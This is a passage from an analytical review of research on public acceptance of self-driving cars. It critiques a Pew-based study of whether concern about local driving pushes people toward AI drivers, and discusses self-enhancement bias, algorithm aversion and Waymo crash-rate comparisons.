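AAA's headline figures can also make the push look larger than it is. Researchers have cited the previous edition of the survey as evidence that 96% of drivers worry about dangerous driving. According to AAA (2025), the 96% had concerns about road safety in general. Distraction, speeding, impairment and aggression together accounted for 65%, while 16% named road maintenance, which a self-driving car would not improve. Drivers who are unhappy with human driving also do not trust self-driving cars without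 evidence. In the 2025 survey, 90% wanted developers to publish safety information and test results before self-driving vehicles are allowed on public roads, the highest support for any of the nine measures.

### How Rafe and Das tested the push

Pew's August 2024 survey also included many questions about artificial intelligence. In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, Rafe and Das (2026) used them to check, on three measures, whether the people most worried about local driving were also the most favourable to AI as a driver.

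*Community driving concern* is how serious a problem people think bad driving is where they live. Pew asked whether each of six behaviours was a major problem, a minor problem or not a problem. Rafe and Das combined the answers into one score, giving more weight to the items that most closely followed the pattern common to all six. Each loading in the table is the correlation between an item and that pattern. The shares come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2024).

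| Behaviour in the local community | Major problem | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Driving while distracted by a phone | 78% | 0.750 |
| Driving too fast | 63% | 0.786 |
| Driving aggressively | 63% | 0.841 |
| Driving under the influence of alcohol | 51% | 0.741 |
| Putting cyclists or pedestrians at risk | 47% | 0.742 |
| Driving under the influence of marijuana | 37% | 0.622 |

*General attitude to AI* is whether a person is on the whole excited or worried about AI, whatever the task. It combines seven questions:

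- whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited (11%) or more concerned (51%)
- whether its effect on the country over 20 years will be positive (16%) or negative (34%)
- whether it is more likely to benefit them (24%) or harm them (43%)
- whether they are comfortable with their control over AI in their lives (19%) or want more (55%)
- whether they will ever trust it to make important decisions for them (13% yes, 63% no)
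- how concerned they are about biased decisions
- how concerned they are about people using AI to impersonate others.

The outcome is a form of endorsement, since it involves no commitment to ride. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) asked people to compare today's AI with professionals at eight jobs, including driving someone from one place to another. Of those asked, 19% said AI would drive better, 20% about the same and 37% worse, while 23% were not sure. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts that autumn, and 51% of them said AI would drive better, the highest share for any of the eight jobs. Rafe and Das scored the public's answers as 1 for worse, 2 for not sure, 3 for about the same and 4 for better.

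They then estimated two regression equations:

general attitude to AI = a × concern + d × driving frequency + e × (concern × driving frequency) + controls + error

rating of AI driving = c × concern + b × general attitude to AI + controls + error

The controls include age, gender, education, race, income, politics, region and familiarity with AI. The product term in the first equation tests whether the link between concern and general attitude depends on how often people drive, and it was not statistically significant (0.009, p = 0.263).

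The three coefficients that matter are:

- a = −0.075: people more concerned about local driving were slightly more worried about AI
- b = 0.338: people keener on AI in general rated it much higher as a driver
- c = 0.037: of two people with the same general attitude to AI, the one more concerned about local driving rated AI slightly higher as a driver.

The indirect effect of concern, through general attitude to AI, is a × b = −0.075 × 0.338 ≈ −0.025. Adding the direct effect gives the total:

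0.037 − 0.025 = +0.012

This effect is on a scale from 1 to 4 and isn't distinguishable from zero. In standard deviations, the direct effect of concern is 0.031 and the total effect is about 0.01. Being a woman had a standardized coefficient of −0.116 in the same equation, nearly four times the size of the direct effect of concern. Together, all the variables in the equation explained 12.4% of the variance in the ratings.

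The study has two advantages over most surveys of self-driving cars. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so the sample represents American adults much better than an online panel of volunteers would. The two attitudes are also clearly separate. Their overlap ratio is 0.145, while several pairs of constructs in the 17-country study of Level 3 cars have ratios above 0.90.

### Why the two effects have opposite signs

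Concern about local driving can raise and lower the same rating at once, as this invented example with exaggerated numbers shows. Suppose 100 people have little concern and 100 have a lot. The table counts those in each group who think AI drives better than people.

| | Keen on AI | Worried about AI | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little concern about driving | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 40 of 100 |
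| A lot of concern about driving | 22 of 40 (55%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 40 of 100 |

Both among people who are keen on AI and among those who are worried about it, support for the AI driver is five points higher for those more concerned about driving. But fewer of the concerned people are keen on AI, which cancels out this direct effect. The last column alone therefore shows no link between opinions of local driving and opinions of AI drivers.

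Rafe and Das call the negative path a "risk spillover". They base it on the affect heuristic, the idea that people judge risks partly by how they feel. On this view, someone who feels surrounded by dangerous drivers becomes more wary in general and sees other risks, including AI, as more serious. The same person may still prefer a computer to human drivers. If both are true, worse driving would not make the public as a whole keener on self-driving cars.

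The survey measured how AI makes people feel but not how local driving does, so it can't show that dread spreads from one subject to the other. A simpler explanation is that some people worry more than others about everything. They would call speeding a major problem and also say they are very concerned about AI, without either worry causing the other. One of Rafe and Das's checks fits this explanation quite well. When they replaced general attitude to AI with people's average rating of AI at five other jobs, such as medical diagnosis, the link with driving concern almost vanished (−0.015, p = 0.284). Concern about driving is therefore associated with unease about AI but hardly at all with a low opinion of what AI can do.

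### Is it about driving at all?

If bad driving pushes people towards AI drivers, it should have no effect on their opinion of AI journalists. Rafe and Das repeated the second equation for five of the other jobs on Pew's list. They left out songwriting because they saw no clear professional standard for it, and they do not mention customer service. The coefficient for driving differs slightly from the 0.037 in the main model.

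| Job | Public says AI would do better | Public says AI would do worse | Direct effect of driving concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a news story | 19% | 41% | 0.073 |
| Drive someone from one place to another | 19% | 37% | 0.041 |
| Decide who gets parole | 10% | 49% | −0.029 |
| Make a medical diagnosis | 26% | 33% | Not significant |
| Make a hiring decision | 11% | 51% | Not significant |
| Decide who gets a loan | 19% | 39% | Not significant |

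The effect on news writing is nearly twice the effect on driving. Rafe and Das conclude that the push is partly specific to driving, and suggest that concern about driving reflects a broader sensitivity to safety that also covers parole and the reliability of news. They proposed this after seeing the results, and it doesn't explain why the same sensitivity would raise support for AI over journalists but lower support for AI on parole boards. People who think badly of their neighbours' driving may also think badly of some other groups, including reporters, in which case 0.041 may partly measure a low opinion of other people.

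The concern questions are about drivers in the local community, while the outcome compares AI with people who drive for a living. Someone can be appalled by neighbours who text at the wheel and still trust a taxi or bus driver, so the push could look weaker than it would in a direct comparison between AI and the neighbours. Liu and colleagues asked passengers about the kind of drivers they ride with and found a standardized coefficient of 0.114 for insecurity about the driver, nearly four times the 0.031 in the Pew data. The two outcomes differ too much for a strict comparison, but a bad driver is probably a stronger push when you are in the car with them.

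The paper's title refers to "deterioration", but the concern score measures how serious the problems are now, so it could be high in a town where driving has been equally bad for 30 years. Pew also asked how driving had changed since 2019, which 49% answered with "less safely", and how often people see road rage, which comes closer to what they have experienced. Rafe and Das used neither question in the score. This is more a problem with the title than with the test, because push-pull models require only that the present option be bad, not that it be getting worse. Still, repeating the analysis with the question about change would be easy, and the result might differ because people often notice a decline more than a steady problem.

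### Does concern come first?

Respondents answered everything in one sitting, so the data can't show whether concern about driving shapes attitudes to AI or the reverse. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2024) puts the driving questions at the end, after the words "Just a few last questions", so people compared AI with human drivers before Pew asked about local driving. The list of driving dangers therefore can't have made them favour AI in that comparison, but many of them may not have been thinking of local drivers when they made it.

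Rafe and Das tried to establish the direction by reversing the chain, so that general attitude to AI affects concern about driving, which then affects the rating. The indirect effect was only −0.003, about an eighth of the original, and they take this as support for their order. But the size of each indirect effect follows from coefficients they already had. Both chains multiply roughly the same weak link between concern and general attitude (−0.075) by a direct effect on the rating, which is 0.037 for concern in the reversed chain and 0.338 for general attitude in the original. The original indirect effect is larger only because general attitude predicts the rating much better than concern does, which would be true whichever attitude came first.

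An unmeasured trait or experience could also produce the indirect effect. Rafe and Das suggest risk aversion, neuroticism and having been in a crash. They found in a sensitivity analysis that such a factor would erase the indirect effect if it made the errors in the two equations correlate at only −0.020, so they advise caution about the whole indirect path.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's coefficients. The indirect effect is a × b, so it is zero only if a or b is zero. Correlated errors of this kind distort b, the strongest link in the model. By the standard formula for this analysis, the correlation would have to be about 0.29 to reduce b to zero, so this link looks much more robust than the paper suggests.

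The weaker part is a, the link between concern and general attitude, which is about 0.073 standard deviations. A trait with a standardized association of about 0.27 with both concern and general attitude would account for all of it, since 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.073. An association of 0.27 is about twice as strong as the one between gender and general attitude to AI, so an ordinary demographic difference wouldn't be enough. A general tendency to worry might be, because both sets of questions are largely about how worried people are.

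Rafe and Das also matched each highly concerned respondent with a less concerned one of similar age, income, politics and so on, and got almost the same indirect effect (−0.022) from 4,524 people. They describe this as quasi-experimental support. But matching can balance only the characteristics the survey measured, which the regressions already took into account, so an unmeasured trait like neuroticism could still bias the result.

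### "Not sure" and other doubtful steps

In Pew's survey, 37% of respondents said AI would drive worse than a professional and 23% were not sure. Rafe and Das ranked the unsure respondents between "worse" and "about the same", reasoning that people without a firm view pick an easy, noncommittal answer, which is less favourable than saying that AI is as good as a person. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* poll gives this some support. It also asked for a comparison with professionals but offered "somewhat worse" as well as "much worse". In total, 54% chose one of these and 14% were not sure. Some people who were unsure in Pew's survey might have chosen "somewhat worse" if they could, although differences in timing and wording may also explain the gap.

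The ranking could still make a small push appear where none exists. "Not sure" counts as 2 on the scale, while people who gave a definite answer average about 2.28. If people who worry about local driving are simply more likely to have an opinion, favourable or not, fewer of them will say "not sure" and their average will rise. But this can't explain much of the direct effect. The share of "not sure" answers would have to fall by about 13 percentage points with each standard deviation increase in concern to explain all of it.

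To check the scale, Rafe and Das ran an ordered logistic regression, which doesn't assume equal steps between the four answers. Concern still had a positive effect (p = 0.035). But the method assumes the answers are in the right order, so it can't test that order. It also assumes that each predictor has the same effect at every step of the scale, and this assumption failed their test for six of nine predictors. They consider this common for questions about attitudes, but a misplaced middle category could also cause it. Leaving out the undecided respondents, or treating them as a separate group, would be a better check.

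The direct effect is also close to the threshold for statistical significance. Because Pew gives some respondents more weight than others, the sample carries about as much information as 3,993 equally weighted people. Rafe and Das say they based their standard errors on this smaller number, but the published errors seem too small for that and match the full sample instead. With corrected errors, the p-value for the direct effect would rise from 0.020 to about 0.05.

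Results for separate groups add little. The link between concern and general attitude was significant among suburban (−0.095) and rural (−0.083) respondents but not urban ones (−0.043), and Rafe and Das suggest that city life weakens the spillover. The gap between the urban and suburban figures is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The indirect effect was about the same among conservatives (−0.020) and liberals (−0.019) but close to zero among moderates, which no one had predicted.

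One of these checks must contain a mistake. When Rafe and Das analysed men and women separately, neither link in the chain was significant for either group. They attributed this to the smaller samples, but the link between general attitude to AI and the rating was more than 21 times its standard error in the full sample, so it should be about 15 times its standard error in a sample half that size. The link was also clearly significant among the 1,235 rural respondents.

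The findings that hold up are modest. General attitude to AI predicts how people rate AI as a driver, and concern about local driving has almost no overall association with that rating. The positive direct effect of this concern might be real, but it is tiny, barely significant and not confined to driving.

Rafe and Das suggest that teaching people about AI may do more for acceptance than anything done about local driving, because the coefficient for general attitude is about nine times the one for concern. But the comparison shows only which attitude better predicts the rating, not which is easier to change or what changing it would do. None of the seven attitude questions tests knowledge, and Kaye and colleagues found that people who know more about automated vehicles intend to use them less.

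### Telling people how badly humans drive

An experiment would be a better test of whether bad driving pushes people towards AI. Researchers could show a random half of respondents the crash figures for their own area, then ask everyone to compare AI with human drivers. The informed half should rate AI higher if the push is real, and should also worry more about AI in general if the spillover is real. Rafe and Das recommend such an experiment, but nobody seems to have published one.

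The closest evidence on whether bad human driving pushes people toward self-driving cars is a poll described in Brookings' *Survey finds only 21 percent willing to ride in a self-driving car*. In July 2018, Darrell West of Brookings polled 2,066 American internet users. In one question, he told them that around 40,000 Americans die in road accidents each year and asked whether self-driving cars would reduce the number of accidents. 23% said yes. In the next question, he told them that an estimated 90% of accidents involve human error, and 27% said yes.

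West concluded that even favourable facts persuade few people. The poll can't really show this, because it had no control group that answered without the facts. Without them, the share who said yes might have been 10% or 30%. The poll also used national totals, which make few people feel personally threatened. It took place four months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, when many respondents probably had that crash in mind.

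A German team has registered an experiment on a related question, *Risk Perception of Autonomous Driving* (Andor et al., 2024). They planned to randomly assign about 3,000 people to a control group or one of two groups that read different information about the risk of autonomous cars, then measure how risky people think the cars are and which policies they accept. The experiment tests the perceived risk of the new option, so even a clear result would provide little evidence on whether bad human drivers push people towards it.

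An experiment on local crashes would also need to be very large, unless the push is much stronger than the Pew data suggest. If the direct effect is 0.031 standard deviations, and the crash figures raised concern by a whole standard deviation, researchers would need about 16,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A short text would probably raise concern by far less. In the Norwegian experiment by Aasvik and colleagues, reassuring sentences changed trust by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

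Following the same people over time may be more practical. Pew interviews members of one panel repeatedly, so some of those who rated local driving in August 2024 probably also answered Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), in which they were asked how comfortable they would be in a driverless car. Researchers could check whether concern about local driving predicts later comfort. They would be measuring a different outcome, though, because the driverless-car questions that Pew has released from that survey don't repeat the comparison with human drivers.

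National trends don't obviously support the push. Road deaths were above 40,000 a year from 2021 to 2023, yet fear of self-driving cars jumped between AAA's 2022 and 2023 surveys. Fear then eased while deaths were falling. If fear and deaths rose and fell together, that would fit a spillover better than a push, but too much else happened in those years, including the news about Cruise, to conclude much from so few data points.

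### On foot rather than on board

Bad human driving may be a clearer push for people outside the car. A pedestrian gives up no control when a computer replaces the driver of an oncoming car, and gains if the computer is more careful. Hulse, Xie and Galea surveyed 925 adults in the UK in 2016 for *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They asked each person to rate the risk of an accident in heavy traffic from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), first as a passenger and then as a pedestrian. The averages below are weighted to correct for a sample that was 64% male.

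| | Human-driven cars | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| As a passenger, everyone | 2.90 | 3.18 |
| As a passenger, men | 2.73 | 2.79 |
| As a passenger, women | 3.06 | 3.54 |
| As a pedestrian, everyone | 3.52 | 3.20 |
| As a pedestrian, men | 3.34 | 2.77 |
| As a pedestrian, women | 3.70 | 3.61 |

The same people thought self-driving cars were riskier than human-driven ones to ride in but less risky to walk near. Both differences are significant, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Women saw clearly more risk as passengers but hardly any less as pedestrians, while men saw almost no extra risk as passengers and much less as pedestrians. The question defined risk as the chance of an accident, so the answers would not have reflected the protection from harassment that some women in Los Angeles associated with driverless services.

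Rafe and Das cite the survey by Hulse and colleagues as evidence that pedestrians and cyclists view self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers do. But Hulse and colleagues asked the same people to imagine themselves in different positions instead of comparing those groups, and never asked for a cyclist's view of self-driving cars. Respondents with and without a driving licence had much the same attitudes to self-driving cars.

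*Sharing roads with automated vehicles*, which compared groups of road users, found that pedestrians were less willing than drivers or cyclists to share the road with fully automated vehicles. This is compatible with Hulse and colleagues' result, because they asked about self-driving and human-driven cars side by side, which let pedestrians count the faults of human drivers in favour of self-driving cars. A question about sharing the road with automated vehicles doesn't mention human drivers, so pedestrians may have thought only about how exposed they are. Hulse and colleagues also recruited through websites, social media and academic mailing lists, which probably attracted people interested in the technology. Only 3% of their respondents were opposed outright to self-driving cars on public roads, whereas 62% of Britons told YouGov in 2026 that the country should not allow cars with no human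 driver on board.

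## Comparing the machine with other drivers and with oneself

In the survey by Hulse and colleagues, people who imagined themselves as pedestrians could compare a self-driving car with the strangers who drive past them. People deciding whether to let a car drive for them can compare it with themselves. Most people think they drive better than average, so evidence that humans drive badly may do little to persuade them, because they can accept the crash statistics and assume that these describe other drivers.

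### A safer car that looks worse

The five imaginary drivers in this table have an average crash rate of 100, so a self-driving car with a rate of 80 is 20% safer than their average.

| Driver | Real crash rate | Rate the driver believes | Safer in the car? | Thinks so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | No | No |
| B | 70 | 40 | No | No |
| C | 90 | 60 | Yes | No |
| D | 110 | 70 | Yes | No |
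| E | 170 | 100 | Yes | Yes |

The car would be safer than three of the five drivers, but E is the only one who expects it to be the safer driver. If engineers cut its rate to 50, it would be safer than all five, but A and B would still expect to drive more safely themselves.

A, B and C really are better than average, because E crashes often enough to raise the average crash rate. So a majority of drivers can be right that they are better than average. But the drivers' beliefs can't all be true, because the crash rates they give themselves average 60, while the actual average is 100.

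### How safe people think they are

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, put two questions to a nationally representative YouGov sample of 2,000 Americans, of whom 1,745 answered both. One was what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent, and the median answer was 66%. The other was how much safer than the average human a driver would have to be before the respondent would accept a ride. For a random half of the sample, the driver was a self-driving car, and for the rest it was a human working for Uber or Lyft whose safety record the company had calculated.

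Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. That matters because a RAND Corporation report cited by Shariff and colleagues estimated that allowing the cars at that level of safety would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

This survey's scale didn't let anyone say they drove worse than average, so in another survey, with 896 usable answers, Shariff and colleagues asked people what share of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Many of them must have overrated themselves, because only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, however many crashes the worst drivers have.

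People who rated their own driving highly also wanted the car to be safer. Whether respondents placed their own driving above or below a given level of safety predicted their willingness to ride at that level better than age or gender did. Some of this link may come from the survey format, since people gave both answers on 100-point sliders and some may drag every slider to the right. The wording of the second survey was also muddled. It explained safety as a reduced risk of death, asked people to answer with the share of drivers the car would have to beat, and labelled the top of the scale "Only if it were 100% safe".

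The pattern does not depend on that questionnaire. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found the same in an online sample of US drivers. Most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads. According to *I'm a SUPER-safe driver! But those OTHER guys…!*, a radio script from The Loh Down on Science, the sample had 500 people, and they wanted the cars to drive as safely as the top 1% of humans. The demand about public roads is the most surprising of the three, because a car that drives worse than I do but better than most people would still make my journey safer if other drivers rode in it.

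*Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others* (Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) compared the automation people prefer for themselves with what they prefer for others. In a nationally representative sample of 580 Americans, half chose a level of automation for themselves and half chose one for other people. According to *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles*, a blog post about the research, the average choice was Level 2 for oneself and Level 3 for others. The result held in a repeat with 193 people. In another experiment, 803 people rated their preference for riding in fully automated cars from 0 to 100, and the average was 40 for themselves and 52 for others.

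People thought the car would be no less capable with them in it, but their opinion of the driver it would replace differed. About 77% rated themselves better than automated vehicles, according to a Harvard Business School article excerpted in Climateer Investing's *A Major Roadblock for Autonomous Cars* (2024). Still, respondents gave a lukewarm 52 out of 100 to a machine that would replace drivers they consider worse than themselves, so their high opinion of their own driving can't be the whole explanation.

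### Does humility make the car more attractive?

If inflated self-ratings cause the high demands, lowering the ratings should lower the demands. Shariff and colleagues tested this in May 2018 with 1,925 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A randomly chosen half read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of three examples. Everyone then rated their own driving and said how safe a driver would have to be to drive them. As before, each person was asked about either a human driver or a self-driving car.

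The lesson lowered self-ratings from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also made people less demanding of human drivers, by about half a standard deviation (calculated from the published test statistics). Their demands of self-driving cars changed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which was not significant (p = 0.16) in a comparison of more than 960 people.

People who think well of their own driving demand more of a self-driving car, but making them more modest barely changed what they demanded. This is the best evidence against treating self-enhancement, the habit of rating oneself too highly, as the main obstacle to acceptance. One possible reason is that many people want the machine to be close to perfect and don't base that standard on their own driving. Respondents' answers about human drivers may have changed simply because they had just entered a lower number for themselves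 and carried it over to the next slider.

### Distrust when safety is equal

The same experiment also isolates algorithm aversion, which is people's reluctance to rely on a computer even when it does as well as a person or better. On average, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Random assignment makes it likely that both groups thought equally well of their own driving, so self-enhancement can't explain the 11-point gap.

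A small group demanded less safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers. In the survey of 896 people, 19 would have ridden in a self-driving car that was among the least safe drivers in the country, but only one would have ridden with a human driver that unsafe. Shariff and colleagues suggest that these are enthusiasts who want to ride in a self-driving car regardless of its safety record.

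Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, put the extra demand at four to five times the safety of human driving. They interviewed 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China, and none of them had to compare a car with anything. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as easy or hard to accept. Some were told that the traffic was human-driven, and others that it was self-driving. The share who accepted a risk fell steadily as it became more frequent:

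share accepting = α − β × log(frequency of the risk)

With one such line for each kind of car, the researchers could calculate the frequency that a given share of people would accept. Half of the Koreans accepted a yearly risk of death of 10 in a million from human-driven cars but only 2.2 in a million from self-driving ones, a ratio of about 4.5. Averaged over several acceptance rates, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

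The ratio is better evidence than the absolute numbers. South Koreans live with an actual road death rate of 85 in a million, more than eight times what half of them said they would accept from human drivers. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American highway safety officials, complains of the same double standard, saying that the public expects flawless machines but quietly accepts the human record. Once people depend on self-driving cars, they may also come to live with more risk from them than they say they would.

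In three further surveys, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked students and other young people to imagine a taxi ride. In the Korean version, 273 students read about either a human taxi driver or a self-driving taxi, each described as being as safe as human drivers are on average. Later, 120 other young Koreans read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. The table gives average scores from 1 to 10, adjusted for age, gender and whether people had a driving licence.

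| | Human driver, average safety | Self-driving, average safety | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Acceptance of the trip's risk | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

People's willingness to ride differed even when safety was equal. The researchers estimated how much of each gap was explained by distrust and how much by fear. Distrust accounted for the lower acceptance of risk, both in this study and among 292 Chinese students, while fear had no clear effect on it. For willingness to ride, the indirect effect of fear was about three times that of distrust (−1.19 and −0.39). So a person may judge the risk of a self-driving taxi tolerable and still not want to get in. However, the researchers estimated these effects from answers given in one sitting and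 did not vary fear or trust.

In any experiment that stipulates equal safety, respondents may not believe the stipulation. The text had just described the drivers' performance as identical, yet respondents' trust in that performance was a full point lower for the machine. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms may therefore be doubt about the stated safety figure. People can see for themselves how the average human drives, but they have to rely on a claim, usually the manufacturer's, about the safety of a new machine. To tell doubt from aversion, researchers could keep the stated safety the same and vary the evidence for it, from a company's promise to a long public record.

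### Blame and loss of control

People may also demand more of self-driving cars because they react more strongly when a machine does the harm. Liu, Wang and Vincent cite earlier work in which people judged crashes involving self-driving cars as more severe and less acceptable than identical crashes involving ordinary cars. Shariff and colleagues connect this with betrayal aversion, a dislike of being harmed by something that was supposed to protect. In one study they describe, people chose between a vaccine that failed 2% of the time and one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. People chose the first, although its total risk was about twice as high (2% against 1.01%). If self-driving cars are marketed on safety, a fatal crash may seem like a similar betrayal.

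People also place some of the blame on the person inside the car. In *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a study of responsibility for crashes of fully automated vehicles, participants in China and South Korea read about identical injuries to a pedestrian. The person in the car was the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a robotaxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three had any control over the driving. Participants held the occupants of the driverless cars more responsible than the taxi passenger, even though they didn't see those occupants as having more control. Robotaxi passengers therefore risk not only injury but also being held partly responsible for a crash they could not have prevented.

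Neither finding shows that blame raises the level of safety people demand. To test this, researchers would have to change whom participants expect to be blamed, for instance by telling half of them that the operator is legally liable for every crash, and then ask what level of safety they require.

Loss of control is a popular explanation for the gap between human and machine drivers, and Shariff and colleagues cite a review in which people trusted an algorithm less the less control they felt they had over its decisions. Their own experiments are evidence against this explanation, because an Uber passenger doesn't hold the wheel either, although the passenger can still ask the driver to slow down. Control may matter more to people who drive themselves, since they would be giving it up. Their preference for less automation in their own car could reflect that loss as well as a high opinion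 of their driving. Asking people about a chauffeur who drives exactly as well as they do would separate the two explanations.

### How often robotaxis crash

The hypothetical cars in these studies were 10% or 50% safer than human drivers, or five times as safe. The newest published figures for a real robotaxi service are on Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

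| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles, while human drivers would have had about ten. Yet only 9% of Los Angeles County residents rated driverless cars safe from crashes in this year's USC survey.

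The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, and anyone can download the data. The choices that matter most are in how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. Waymo raises the police count of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the difference would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous.

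*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, found a smaller but still large difference. The researchers work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even a scraped bumper, so the researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often.

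Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied a lot by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers in Austin but less often in San Francisco (by 35%), Los Angeles (71%) and Phoenix (76%). The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would be expected to have only about two crashes in that distance. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, but that figure leaves out crashes without injuries and compares the cars with human drivers on the city's riskier streets.

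Both comparisons leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. The figures don't cover other companies. Calculating crash rates requires mileage data, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that this limits studies to operators that publish their mileage. Deaths are even rarer than serious injuries, and a RAND estimate cited by Shariff and colleagues found that it would take billions of miles to demonstrate a safety advantage.

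None of this makes it likely that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than the average driver on the same streets. But the average includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* sets out two stricter standards: a sober driver who always watches the road, and the "careful and competent" driver whom the safety researcher Phil Koopman prefers. Waymo uses the first standard in some of its research but can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

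*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for all human drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars with modern safety features, so the stricter comparison hardly changed the result.

The machine's lead is much narrower when it is compared with how well people think they drive. The median American in the YouGov survey claimed to drive well enough to eliminate 66% of accidents. A robotaxi with 68% fewer crashes would barely match that self-assessment, and nearly half of the respondents would think they drove better.

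### Telling people the car is safer

Safety information can raise willingness to ride, at least when the claimed safety gain is large. In the Korean surveys, willingness was 4.64 for a self-driving taxi of average safety and 5.58 for one that was five times as safe, compared with about 6.1 for the human driver. Liu, Wang and Vincent conclude that a self-driving car has to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable.

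The surveys support this only loosely. The people who read about the safer taxi answered in a separate survey, so they may have differed from the others in ways that the adjustment missed. The researchers tested only one level of safety, and a taxi described as twice as safe might have done almost as well. Fear also remained well above its level for a human driver (5.36 against about 3.5), so a better safety figure seems to restore trust more easily than it reduces fear.

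A car that is five times as safe has 80% fewer crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure for injuries. Yet only 7% of Americans in YouGov's May poll rated a driverless car the safer ride. Either most people haven't heard the figures or they don't believe them, and the poll doesn't show which. People may believe a safety figure more readily when a researcher states it as fact in an experiment than when the company selling the rides publishes it. The Norwegian experiment suggests that general reassurance has much less effect than a number.

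Even people who believe the safety figure for self-driving cars may see little benefit for themselves. If a car eliminates 80% of accidents, an average driver who switches to it gains the full 80 percentage points, but drivers who think they already avoid 66% see a gain of only 14. Shariff and colleagues report that an American motorist's lifetime chance of dying in a crash was 1 in 572 in 2017. If deaths fell in step with accidents, switching would save about 1 in 700 average drivers, but the self-confident driver would put the figure at about 1 in 4,100. Either benefit is harder to notice than an hour a day free from driving.

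Shariff and colleagues therefore doubt that companies should advertise safety at all. They argue that safety claims can't persuade people who demand near-perfection, remind everyone else of danger, and make each crash look like a broken promise. The last point is plausible, but they did not test advertising. Safety claims might also persuade third parties such as city councils, whose members decide about other people's driving rather than their own.

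Crash reports shape opinion through their tone as well as their content. Priscilla Wong of University College London gave 600 drivers in Britain and Hong Kong a news story about an imaginary fatal crash. Those who read a version with subjective information considered self-driving cars less safe than those who read only the facts. Watching the car drive may work differently from reading about it. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), by a team that includes Jessie Yang and Feng Zhou, describes an experiment that varies whether an automated car makes an error and traces how emotions then affect trust. Participants can judge the car's performance for themselves instead of relying on a stipulated figure.

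### Safer than whom?

The perceived safety advantage of a self-driving car is a difference between two estimates:

safety advantage = perceived risk with the reference driver − perceived risk with the car

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, changing the driver the car was compared with changed what people wanted, even though the estimate for the car stayed the same. Technology-acceptance questionnaires don't specify a driver for comparison. Nordhoff and colleagues, for example, asked whether a Level 3 car would get people to their destination "more safely". Nervous and confident drivers may each have compared the car with themselves and reached opposite answers, while someone who usually rides with a reckless brother may have compared it with him. The answers all went into one usefulness score. The trust and perceived-risk scales have the same problem, because "safe" without a comparison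 can mean safer than a taxi or safe enough to forget about.

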